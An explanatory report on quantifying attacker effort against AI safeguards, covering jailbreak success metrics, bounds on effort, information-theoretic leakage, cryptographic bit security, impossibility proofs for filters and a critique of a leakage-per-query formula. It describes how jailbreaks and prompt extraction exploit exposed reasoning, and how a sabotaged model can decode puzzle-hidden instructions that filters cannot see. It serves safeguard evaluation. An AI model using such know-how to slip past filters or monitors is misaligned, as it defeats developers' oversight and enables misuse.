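# Information-theoretic measures of attacker effort against AI safeguards

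## What attacker effort means and how it can be measured

Attacker effort is the resources someone must use to make an AI model give help that its developer wants to withhold. Most of these models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer written requests and carry out tasks on a computer. They can handle chemistry, biology and programming well enough to be useful to a person planning serious harm. Developers therefore add safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor users and ban accounts. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets the help despite these safeguards.

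One bad answer is rarely worth much to an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models by attacking them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on that work, AISI researcher Davies distinguishes a one-off toxic reply from a universal jailbreak, a recipe that keeps producing harmful and accurate information over many exchanges. Studies differ on how universal a jailbreak has to be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring an automatic procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as it would without safeguards. The effort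 needed to meet the first standard therefore can't be used as an estimate for the second.

### From "can it be broken?" to "at what cost?"

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. Testing only whether a system can be jailbroken therefore cannot rank these systems. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) draws on classical computer security, which rates a system by its work factor, the computing effort an adversary needs to breach it. This measure distinguishes attacks that are merely possible from those that are feasible with realistic resources.

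AI testers have mostly reported the attack success rate instead, which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack works within a fixed number of queries. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. With a limit of ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) also criticises the measure for ignoring this difference, and discounts each success by the number of extra steps it took. The tester chooses the size of the discount, so the score combines a measurement with a judgement about how much a delay matters.

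*TRACE* (2026) has a simpler fix. It divides the average spend per request by the success rate. An attacker who spends two dollars per request and succeeds on one request in ten pays 20 dollars per success. The division works in any unit. But if the other nine requests would stay blocked however much the attacker spent, the 20 dollars gets an answer to some request, which may not be the one the attacker needs answered.

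### The units and their gaps

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Messages to the model under attack | The length and cost of each message; preparation elsewhere |
| Tokens | The word fragments a model reads and writes | Human labour; price differences between models |
| Dollars | Usually tokens multiplied by the provider's price | Usually skill, software and the trouble of getting accounts |
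| Expert hours | A skilled tester's working time | Machine costs; earlier discoveries the tester draws on |
| Computing | Arithmetic operations, or machine time | Human ingenuity; access to the model |
| Bits | How much the attacker learns | What it costs to learn it |

Attacks that use similar numbers of queries can require very different amounts of computing. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for every token, so a 300-token answer from a model with eight billion parameters takes about 4.8 trillion operations. Some attacks need little more than one such run per attempt, while others run the model over a hundred times to choose the next attempt. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three attacks on an eight-billion-parameter model before it had any safety training. All three succeeded on practically every request within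 ten queries, but reaching a 50% success rate took about 9 trillion operations per request with the least demanding attack and 59 trillion with the most demanding. The operation count they use doesn't account for memory limits, delays or how well the work splits across machines, and outsiders cannot compute it for a commercial model whose size is secret.

Expert hours are probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by difficulty, but they depend heavily on what is already public. AISI needed ten minutes to get past the safeguards of one system and over seven hours for another released six months later. The tester used a known weakness in the first system, so the ten minutes don't include the time spent discovering it.

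Dollar figures are incomplete in a similar way. Timm and colleagues count only the cost of queries for an attacker who already has their software and collection of 67 techniques, and they present the results as a relative comparison of models rather than an absolute price.

### Finding a break, reusing it, doing harm with it

All of these units usually measure the effort of finding a jailbreak for the first time. Later users may need almost no effort, because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, people who mean no harm may share the jailbreaks they find, and others may sell them. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak therefore protects the public only while the jailbreak stays private. Once it spreads, that protection is lost until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

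Reusing an attack still takes effort. Providers patch prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues adapted published methods instead of copying them. Bans also add to the effort. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that leaves its testers' accounts open during the main test but adds time to a tester's total for every ban that would have followed in real use. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

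Attackers can also reuse a jailbreak by transferring it from one model to another, which can save a lot of effort or only a little. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attack texts on a small open model, where the texts worked on 99% of requests, and sent them to a larger model that stood in for a closed commercial one. The texts worked on 15% of requests there, and using more computation on the small model barely changed that figure.

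A person with a jailbroken answer still has to understand it, obtain materials and carry out the work before any harm occurs. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Timm and colleagues did not measure accuracy or uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from access to the model.

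*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of filters built by the AI company Anthropic, gives a rough idea of how this last kind of effort can grow. It takes the most successful tester's record as a baseline and assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a harmful process, with partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, an attacker gets detailed answers to every step of a ten-step process about 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). This estimate favors the safeguard, because attackers can ask again, failures may cluster on a few hard steps, and partial information may be enough for someone who can fill in the rest.

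How much a jailbreak's difficulty matters also depends on how long the whole misuse attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. A few hours of jailbreaking adds little to an attempt that long.

### Upper and lower bounds on effort

L is the least effort that would defeat a given safeguard. Nobody observes L directly, but a successful attack gives an upper bound. If a tester succeeds in seven hours, L is at most seven hours. A later success with less effort lowers the bound. A failure doesn't change it, because somebody else might have succeeded with the same effort or less.

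This is an old difficulty in machine learning. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal": the defender has to show that no attack works. Their arithmetic for random testing is discouraging. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails once in a billion, and a real attacker does not search at random. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) puts the point as a matter of logic: attacks can show the presence of weaknesses but never their absence. (That literature often describes attacks as giving a *lower* bound. It means a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, which is the same fact as an upper bound on the effort needed.)

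Failed searches still produce numbers that look like lower bounds on attacker effort. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random combinations of techniques against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. Zero successes in 1,000 independent trials gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations would work. Pricing a search from that bound gives their published figure of more than $14,200 for each model and domain.

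The figure does bound the expected effort for an attacker who draws at random from the same pool and tests each draw in the same way, but it is little guide to the effort other attackers would need. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, random draws produced 18 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 tries (under 2%), while combinations chosen by one experienced tester produced 231 in 500 (46%) against the same safeguard. The tester's 500 combinations also failed against the two resistant models, which is better evidence of those models' strength, but the study excluded every attack that adapts to the model's replies.

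Establishing a true lower bound on attacker effort requires a proof. For image classifiers, researchers can sometimes certify that no alteration of a picture below a stated size will change the model's answer. The certificate covers every method of making such alterations, including methods not yet invented, but it does not cover larger alterations. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) distinguishes certification, which provides a guarantee under the assumptions of its method, from testing with stronger attacks, which provides stronger evidence. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on the size of an alteration match real threats poorly, but they defend working with these limits because the problem is at least well defined.

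Without a proof, a lower bound on attacker effort sometimes rests on an assumption about people. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices need at least as much time as the red team (the hired attackers), provided the red team is more competent on average, as well resourced and properly motivated. This seems reasonable for one novice against one expert. It looks weaker for a public model with a very large number of users, where one lucky find can circulate, and this is part of why Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release. The motivation condition can also fail. Testers in *Constitutional Classifiers* received their payout as soon as they reached half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

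### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory is useful here because it can put an upper limit on how much an attacker learns from a reply, whatever method the attacker uses. These limits rely mainly on two quantities.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an unknown quantity. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and entropy averages the surprise over all outcomes:

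H(T) = Σ p(t) · log₂(1/p(t))

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Now take an event with a 1% chance, say a prompt that works one time in a hundred. Its success would carry 6.64 bits of surprise and its failure only 0.0145, so the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. The entropy is low because "it will fail" is nearly always the right guess. (Min-entropy, a relative of this measure, looks only at how often the single best guess is right.)

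Mutual information is the average reduction in that uncertainty from seeing something else. If T is what the attacker wants to know and Z is what the reply shows, then

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

where H(T|Z) is the average entropy of T that remains once Z is known. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, write the same quantity as the average of log₂ [p(z,t) / (p(z)p(t))], and they use it as their measure of leakage per query.

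Suppose T is the result of a fair coin flip and Z is a yes/no signal that matches it 90% of the time. After the signal the odds are 90 to 10, which leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so the signal conveys 0.53 bits. A signal that is right 60% of the time conveys only 0.03 bits, and one that is right half the time conveys nothing.

Applied to the 1% event, the same 90% signal conveys about 0.025 bits, roughly a twentieth of what it conveyed before. Most of its positives are false alarms, so a "yes" raises the chance of the event from 1% to only about 8%. Even a perfect signal could convey no more than 0.08 bits, because that was the initial uncertainty about the event. The number of bits a reply leaks therefore depends on what the attacker was unsure about as well as on the model.

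### Three things called leakage

Researchers use "leakage" for information about at least three different unknowns, and bits of information about one can't be converted into bits about another. For example, a refusal that reveals which phrase triggered the filter helps an attacker even though it contains nothing dangerous. An accurate answer to an innocent chemistry question may bring someone closer to building a weapon without any safeguard failing.

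For jailbreaks, Kaneko and Baldwin treat whether an attack works as the unknown. The clues are whatever the service displays, which can be the answer, the probabilities the model gave to each token, or its visible reasoning. A yes/no unknown holds at most one bit of information.

The same paper treats stealing a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that users do not see, as a separate task. The unknown is then a whole text, which holds far more than one bit. Even a random six-digit code holds about 20 bits. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies a subtler version of this task, in which an adversary infers a secret in the model's context from replies that look harmless. The adversary knows the secret's length in advance but sees only the text of the replies, so the measured leakage is a lower bound on what someone with access to the model's internals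 could extract.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) focuses on dangerous knowledge itself. Its attacker wants the answer to a forbidden question and tries to infer it over several interactions with a model that appears safe. Mutual information is a poor measure here because it counts any reduction in uncertainty, including growing confidence in a harmless conclusion. The paper therefore defines impermissible information leakage, which counts only how much more confident the attacker becomes in the answers the safeguard is meant to protect.

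## Measuring difficulty in bits: cryptography and guessing

Cryptographers use bits to measure how much work an attack takes. When they rate a cipher at 128 bits, they mean that breaking it takes roughly as much work as trying every key of 128 binary digits, or 2¹²⁸ steps. Each extra bit doubles the work. On this scale, the gap between AISI's ten-minute jailbreak and its seven-hour one is a little over 5 bits.

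### Cost divided by success

Most attacks fail some of the time, so a rating has to combine cost and success. Lee (2024), in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage*, reviews the usual convention, under which an attack with cost T and success probability e counts as

log₂(T/e) bits.

Suppose an attack takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million) and succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰ (about one time in a thousand). Then T/e is 2³⁰, and the attack counts as 30 bits. Dividing by e makes sense because the attacker can try again. Running the attack 1,024 times takes 2³⁰ steps and gives a 63% chance of at least one success.

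A scheme's security is the lowest number of bits that any attack achieves. For a scheme with a 30-bit key, trying every key takes 2³⁰ steps and always works, while a single random guess takes one step and works with probability 2⁻³⁰. Both come to 30 bits, so the scheme's security is at most 30 bits. As with jailbreaks, each known attack gives only an upper bound on security. A claim of "128 bits" is a lower bound that also covers undiscovered attacks, and it normally rests on a conjecture that some mathematical problem is hard.

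### Attacks that only tell two things apart

The formula works less well when the attacker must answer a yes/no question. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that should look random. The attacker sees a string and must decide whether it came from the generator or is truly random. A coin flip is right half the time, so cryptographers count only the margin above one half as success.

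This leads to a strange result. Lee describes a very quick attack that beats chance by about 2⁻⁶⁴ against any generator with a 128-bit seed. By the formula, no such generator offers much more than 64 bits of security, even if finding the seed takes 2¹²⁸ steps. (The attack also uses advice prepared in advance for the particular generator, and the formula doesn't charge for the preparation.)

The cryptographers Micciancio and Walter proposed a refinement in 2018. Their attacker may answer "don't know". If a is the chance of giving an answer and b is the chance that a given answer is right, then d = 2b − 1 runs from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for certainty. The attack counts as

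log₂(T / (a·d²)) bits.

The square comes from statistics, since it takes about 1/d² tosses to notice that a coin has a bias of size d.

Suppose an attack of 2²⁰ steps learns the truth one time in 1,024 and otherwise learns nothing. If the attacker says "don't know" the rest of the time, a is 2⁻¹⁰ and d is 1, which gives 30 bits. If the attacker flips a coin instead, a is 1 and d is 2⁻¹⁰, which gives 40 bits. The attacker learns the same amount in both cases, but in the second the output doesn't show which answers are known and which are guesses. A novice who can't tell a correct chemistry answer from a plausible wrong one has a similar problem.

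Lee objects that the 2018 definition relies on an artificial random variable with no intuitive meaning. The definition also leaves out the standard test for forged digital signatures, and it can give different ratings to two games that are essentially the same. Lee instead measures the total work an attacker must do before an observer who sees only wins and losses can tell the attacker from a dummy player who learns nothing. A similar comparison would be useful for safeguards too, because an attacker could have guessed or looked up some of what a jailbreak provides.

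### How many guesses?

Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, considered a codebreaker who tries possible keys one at a time. The best strategy is to start with the most likely key and work down. If the probabilities in that order are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the average number of guesses is

G = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + …

This average is called the guessing entropy, although it is measured in guesses, not bits. Min-entropy depends only on p₁, the probability that the first guess is correct, and equals log₂(1/p₁).

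One secret is equally likely to be any of eight passwords. A second is a favourite password with probability 1/2, or one of 16 others, each with probability 1/32.

| | Eight equal passwords | One favourite and 16 others |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Average number of guesses | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Chance that the first guess is right | 12.5% | 50% |
| Min-entropy | 3 bits | 1 bit |

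The two secrets have the same Shannon entropy, or average uncertainty. The second takes slightly more guesses on average, because an attacker who misses the favourite still has 16 equally likely candidates to try. But an attacker with only one guess is four times as likely to succeed against the second secret as against the first.

Massey proved that when the Shannon entropy H is at least 2 bits, the average number of guesses G is at least 2ᴴ/4 + 1, which is 3 for both secrets in the table. Entropy gives no useful upper limit on G. Suppose one of a million possible keys has a probability of 99% and the others share the remaining 1% equally. The entropy is about 0.28 bits, much less than the 1 bit of a coin flip, yet the average number of guesses is 5,001. No attacker is likely to need close to that number, since 99% need one guess and the rest need about half a million on average. Average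 times to jailbreak can mislead in the same way if a few requests are far harder than the others.

### Smith's two programs

Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) showed that the same weakness affects measures of leakage. His example uses two programs that handle a secret number and print something an attacker can read. The secret is 64 bits long, and every value is equally likely.

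The first program checks whether the last three bits of the secret are all zero. If they are, which happens one time in eight, it prints the entire secret. Otherwise it prints the number 1. The second program always prints only the last nine bits of the secret.

An attacker who reads the first program's output can name the whole secret at least an eighth of the time, while an attacker who reads the second program's output still has 55 unknown bits and guesses correctly about once in 36 million billion tries. The first program nevertheless looks slightly safer by mutual information, because it leaks 8.17 bits and the second leaks 9. Nearly all of the 8.17 comes from multiplying a 1/8 chance by 64 bits. An average number of leaked bits can thus hide a small chance of revealing the whole secret, which is the risk that matters most. A safeguard with the same weakness could be a filter that blocks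 almost every dangerous request but occasionally lets a complete answer through.

### Min-entropy leakage and gain functions

Smith's remedy is to measure the attacker's chance of success directly. He calls the probability of the best single guess the vulnerability of the secret. Let V be the vulnerability before the attacker sees any output, and V′ the average vulnerability afterwards. Min-entropy leakage is

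log₂(V′/V).

The first program raises the chance of a correct guess from 2⁻⁶⁴ to about 1/8, so it leaks about 61 bits. The second still leaks 9 bits. An attacker with m guesses succeeds with probability at most m times the vulnerability, so when the vulnerability is low, a modest number of guesses is also unlikely to succeed.

Dividing by V accounts for what the attacker could have guessed anyway. Espiritu, Kamara and Moataz (2025), in *Bayesian Leakage Analysis*, criticise studies of encrypted databases for reporting only the share of secrets an attack recovers. They subtract the success rate of an attacker who has the same background knowledge but sees no leak. In the password table, such an attacker recovers half of the secrets by always guessing the most common password. The share of harmful questions a jailbroken model answers correctly has the same defect if nobody measures how many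 the attacker could answer without the model.

Min-entropy leakage considers only an attacker who gets one guess. Smith adds a third program, which always prints all but the last three bits of the secret. Its min-entropy leakage is practically the same as the first program's, because a single guess is again right about one time in eight. But with eight guesses, an attacker always gets the secret from the third program, while the chance of success against the first stays at about an eighth.

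Gain functions account for such differences by assigning a value to each action for each possible secret. The attacker chooses the action with the highest average gain, and leakage compares that gain before and after the attacker sees the output. Suppose a right guess gains 1, a wrong guess loses 1 because it sets off an alarm, and staying silent gains 0. An attacker facing the first program knows when it has printed the secret, guesses only then, and gains 1/8 on average. Against the third program, a guess is right with probability 1/8, so its average gain is 1/8 − 7/8 = −3/4 and the attacker does better to stay silent. This scoring resembles a monitored service that bans accounts, while allowing eight guesses without penalty is closer to the situation of someone who has downloaded the model.

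Different choices of gains can reverse a ranking. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, argue that no single measure can be best for every use. They also prove that a broad family of measures, including mutual information and min-entropy leakage, all approach their maximum values exponentially fast as independent observations of the same secret accumulate. The choice of measure therefore matters most for attackers who see only a few replies.

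Bits per reply also don't simply add up. A password checker reveals only whether a guess is right, while a different test might reveal whether the secret is larger or smaller than the guess. Smith points out that each test has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit when used once. After ten tests, however, the password checker can separate the possible secrets into at most 11 groups, a total leakage of about 3.5 bits, while the comparison test can separate them into 1,024, a total of 10 bits. A bare refusal is more like the password checker, since it rules out one attempt and reveals little about the rest.

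### Search difficulty

For a jailbreak, the nearest thing to guessing a key is trying candidate attacks until one works. If p is the share of candidates that work, search difficulty is

log₂(1/p) bits.

If one candidate in 1,024 works, the difficulty is 10 bits, and an attacker who draws at random needs 1,024 tries on average. This is the cryptographic formula when each try takes one unit of effort. If each try takes 64 units instead, the difficulty rises by 6 bits, to 16.

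Here p depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard. It is the sum, over all candidates, of the chance of drawing a candidate times the chance that it works:

p = Σ q(c) · s(c)

Only s describes the safeguard. A tester who adds useless candidates until the pool holds 1,048,576 raises the difficulty from 10 bits to 20 without improving the safeguard. An attacker who has read about similar systems and draws the working candidate a quarter of the time faces a difficulty of 2 bits. FAR.AI's random and expert-chosen searches against Gemini 3.1 Pro differed in the same way. A figure for search difficulty therefore means little without a description of how the tester drew the candidates.

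Averaging difficulty across requests can also mislead. Suppose half of all harmful requests have a difficulty of 1 bit and the other half 19 bits. The average is 10 bits, which suggests about a thousand tries, but half of the requests take only two tries on average. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the logarithm gives about 2 bits. Neither number describes both the easy and the hard requests, so it is better to report the whole distribution.

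A search that finds nothing supports a lower bound on difficulty, not a claim that the difficulty is infinite. For example, FAR.AI's 1,000 failed random draws support a claim of at least 8.4 bits against that method of drawing. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer tries, and the leakage-per-query theorem is an attempt to estimate how many.

### What carries over to AI safeguards

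A cryptographic rating applies to a fixed game. In Lee's definition, a challenger follows set rules and a procedure decides whether the attacker has won. Jailbreaking has no agreed winning condition. For example, standards differ on what counts as a universal jailbreak. A developer may also change the filters during the test.

Cryptographers also know how a key is generated. Software draws it at random, usually with every value equally likely, so cryptographers can calculate an attacker's chance of guessing it. Jailbreaks don't come from a known distribution. A safeguard's weaknesses come from its training and design, and the order in which people try attacks depends on their skill and on what others have published.

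The hard problems behind cryptography have also had far more scrutiny than AI safeguards. Experts have tried for decades to factor large numbers quickly, and their failure is evidence, though not proof, that the task is hard. An AI safeguard may be only a few months old. Its details are often secret too, so some of its measured difficulty may disappear when they leak. Cryptographers normally avoid this problem by publishing the algorithm and keeping only the key secret.

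The division T/e assumes that tries are independent, that each takes the same effort, and that the attacker recognises success. But bans can make later tries take more effort, and repeating a request doesn't help if the model always refuses it.

Parts of the cryptographic method still apply to AI safeguards. A tester can report the attacker's effort and success together, compare the attacker with someone who has no access to the model, and state which class of attackers the result covers. The claim "this safeguard has 8.4 bits of security" is not meaningful unless it specifies the attack, as in "at least 8.4 bits against random draws from this pool."

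### The computational limits of filters

Cryptography also applies to safeguards more directly, because it can be used to show that some filters are bound to fail. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove several such results in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

Their main theorem concerns a filter that rejects prompts that would lead to harmful output. The filter's builder may query the model during training, but the filter does not have full access to the model's internal workings when in use. It must run much faster than the model and accept ordinary prompts with high probability. The ordinary prompts must also have high entropy, which means that there are very many of them. Under these conditions, for any source of ordinary prompts, there exist a model and an attacker whose prompts no such filter can distinguish from ordinary ones. The attacker needs about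 as much time to write a prompt as the ordinary source does.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These take little time to make and a long time to solve. In the best-known version, the task is to find the result of squaring a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The person who made n by multiplying two primes can use the primes to take a shortcut. For an n of 2,048 bits, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications however large t is. As far as anybody knows, everyone else has to do all t squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

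Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to lock a harmful instruction inside the random choices that select an ordinary-looking prompt. Those choices must have high entropy to hold the hidden instruction. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not, so the hardness of a mathematical problem, which usually protects the defender, here protects the attacker.

The model in this proof is specially built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that it "may exhibit contrived behavior", but argue that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real losses. They cite a 2016 attack that took over 60 million dollars from programs running on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a fair reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that any commercial model has the weakness.

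Two further theorems cover stronger filters, including ones slower than the model, provided they run in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation. Both require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or through a public key whose matching secret key only the model holds. They rely on standard cryptographic tools, with one-way functions for the shared key and public-key encryption for the public key. The theorems describe a model that somebody has sabotaged or that works against its developer, which is a different threat from a user looking for a jailbreak.

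Filtering the output instead doesn't always remove the difficulty. Ball and colleagues show that for every model there is a second model with a similar running time, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's safe ones. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model. But the proof uses a definition of harm chosen for the purpose, in which a puzzle hides whether an output is harmful. They note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is more relevant to a business plan with hidden consequences than to plain instructions for making a weapon. A related result shows that filters that rewrite prompts can fail whenever a hidden watermark would survive the same rewriting.

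All of these theorems prove that a bad case exists, which rules out a guarantee that an external filter will work for every model. They do not give the number of queries, dollars or hours needed to defeat a particular filter on a particular model. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety, a stronger claim than the proofs support for ordinary trained models, where a filter that uses little compute may still stop most attackers. But the gap in computing power that the main theorem relies on does exist in practice, because developers want filters that use much less compute than the model. Such a filter may miss a meaning that only the larger model can decode.

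## Information leaked per query and the number of queries needed

Kaneko and Baldwin propose a formula for how many queries an attacker who learns from replies needs, given how much information each reply leaks. Kaneko became interested in the question when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that shows users its reasoning, according to *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI. The formula is wrong for jailbreaks, but a corrected version works for attackers who want to recover a long secret. The experiments are of interest whether or not the formula holds.

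### The claimed minimum

As before, T is the attacker's target, such as whether a jailbreak works or what a system prompt contains. Z is what one reply shows, and the leakage per query is I(Z;T), or I for short. If ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, the theorem requires at least

log₂(1/ε) / I queries.

When the attacker chooses each query in light of earlier replies, I is the leakage of the most revealing query available.

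For an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of failure, the number of queries needed is about log₂(100), or 6.64, divided by the number of bits leaked per query. An attack should therefore take about 66 queries against a service that leaks 0.1 bits per query, and about 664 against one that leaks 0.01 bits. Halving the leakage doubles the number of queries. Reducing the accepted chance of failure a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, also only doubles it.

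According to a second theorem, an attacker can succeed with roughly the number of queries the formula gives when the target is a yes/no value and both values are equally likely. The attacker does this by weighing the evidence after each reply and stopping once it is strong enough. Together, the two theorems would make the formula an estimate of the queries needed as well as a minimum.

### What the experiments found

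Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks were meant to jailbreak the model, extract its system prompt, or recover articles that the researchers had trained it to forget. A jailbreak counted as successful if an automatic moderation service flagged the reply as harmful. A recovered text counted if it scored at least 0.80 for similarity with the original.

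The researchers compared four levels of disclosure: the answer alone, the answer with each token's probability, the answer with the model's reasoning, and all of these together. Two of the attack methods were adaptive, meaning they used each reply to choose the next query. Another was fixed and reworded the request until something worked. Every attack stopped after 2,000 queries.

For each model, the researchers plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage on logarithmic axes. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage, the points fall on a line with a slope of −1. The adaptive attacks had average slopes between −0.97 and −1.03. The fixed attack had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, so its query counts bore little relation to leakage.

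One adaptive result differed significantly from −1 at the 5% level (p = 0.039), although the text reports that none did. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so this matters little.

Adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the reasoning. The paper's conclusion describes a drop from thousands of queries to tens for jailbreaks, but "thousands" is hard to reconcile with a limit of 2,000 queries.

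### Checking the formula on simple cases

The checks that follow are new calculations and do not come from the papers cited.

Suppose T is the result of a fair coin flip and the reply reveals it perfectly. The leakage is 1 bit, and the attacker knows T after one query. But according to the formula, the attacker needs 6.6 queries for a 1% chance of error and about 20 for a one-in-a-million chance.

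The formula also fails for noisy signals. A yes/no signal that matches a fair coin flip 68.4% of the time leaks 0.1 bits. An attacker can repeat the query and take the majority answer, which is wrong 1.15% of the time after 35 queries and 0.97% after 37. So 37 queries are enough to bring the error rate below 1%, while the formula gives 66.4. An attacker who instead stops as soon as one answer leads the other by six needs about 16 queries on average, again with an error rate just under 1%.

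The formula has a different problem when success is rare. If a prompt works 1% of the time, someone who always predicts failure is wrong 1% of the time without sending any queries. But a signal can leak at most 0.08 bits about this outcome, so the formula gives a minimum of at least 82 queries for the same error rate.

Kaneko and Baldwin also write that the number of queries an attacker needs drops sharply, from about 1/ε with almost no leakage to log(1/ε) with even a small leak, where ε is the accepted failure rate. Neither theorem shows this, and blind guessing is a counterexample. An attacker whose tries each have an independent 1% chance of working needs 459 tries for a 99% chance of success and 917 for a 99.99% chance. Reducing the accepted failure rate by a factor of 100 only doubles the number of tries, even though the attacker learns nothing from any reply.

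### The faulty step

The proof begins with Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the probability of error to the remaining uncertainty. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) explains that an attacker who wants a small chance of error must obtain nearly as much information as their initial uncertainty.

For a yes/no target, the inequality gives

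h(ε) ≥ H(T) − N·I

where N is the number of queries, H(T) is the initial uncertainty, and h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. The right-hand side is the least uncertainty that can remain after N queries. An attacker who is wrong at most 1% of the time can have no more than h(0.01), or 0.08 bits, of uncertainty left. Rearranging gives a valid minimum:

N ≥ (H(T) − h(ε)) / I.

Kaneko and Baldwin start from the correct inequality and correctly observe that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε) (0.08 versus 6.64), but it doesn't follow, as they conclude, that N·I must be at least log₂(1/ε). Replacing h(ε) with 6.64 in Fano's inequality shows only that N·I is at least 1 − 6.64, which is negative and so rules out nothing. The conclusion also makes no sense, because an attacker never has to learn 6.64 bits about a question whose answer contains at most one.

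Another formula in the same paper contradicts the result. For a secret with K equally likely values, it gives a minimum of

((1 − ε)·log₂K − 1) / I.

With K = 2 and a 1% chance of error, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.01/I. This bound is valid but puts no limit on the number of queries needed for a yes/no target, for which the minimum claimed in the theorem is 6.64/I.

The corrected minimum agrees with all of the simple cases:

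| Case, with 1% error | Claimed minimum | Corrected minimum | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, perfect signal (1 bit) | 6.6 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Fair coin, noisy signal (0.1 bits) | 66.4 | 9.2 | 37, or about 16 on average with early stopping |
| Success 1% likely, perfect signal (0.08 bits) | 82 | 0 | 0 |

The October 2025 preprint by Kaneko and Baldwin and the final conference version both contain the faulty step, although the final version changes one of the assumptions around it. Others have since adopted the formula, including *Spore* (2026), a study of how attackers extract private data from language models, which uses it unchanged to calculate the minimum number of queries.

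### Where log(1/ε) comes from

The corrected minimum number of queries barely grows as the attacker requires more certainty. For a fair coin, it never exceeds 1/I, even at an error rate of one in a billion. When signals are noisy, more certainty does require more queries, and log(1/ε) correctly describes the increase. The log(1/ε) term comes from hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics that studies how much data it takes to tell two explanations apart.

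Here the two explanations are "T is yes" and "T is no", and each makes some replies more likely than others. If both are equally likely at the start, I equals a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different the two distributions of replies are. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, prove that

log₂(1/ε) / I

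independent replies are always enough for an error rate of ε. This is exactly the number that Kaneko and Baldwin present as a minimum. A provider who sets a limit just below it may expect the attacker to fail. But the theorem of Richter and colleagues guarantees only that an attacker who reaches the number succeeds, and one who stays below it may succeed too.

The logarithm appears because each new reply multiplies an upper bound on the chance of error by a fixed factor, about 0.93 for the noisy coin signal. A perfect signal brings the chance of error to zero at once, so greater certainty requires no extra queries.

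To turn this into a minimum number of queries, researchers instead measure how far apart the distributions are with the Hellinger divergence. If p and q are the probabilities of a reply under the two explanations, this divergence is 1 minus the sum of √(p·q) over all possible replies. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) reviews the known result that, when the two explanations are equally likely, the number of replies needed is log(1/ε) divided by the Hellinger divergence, up to a constant factor. This holds only when the signal is weak enough, so it does not apply to a perfect signal.

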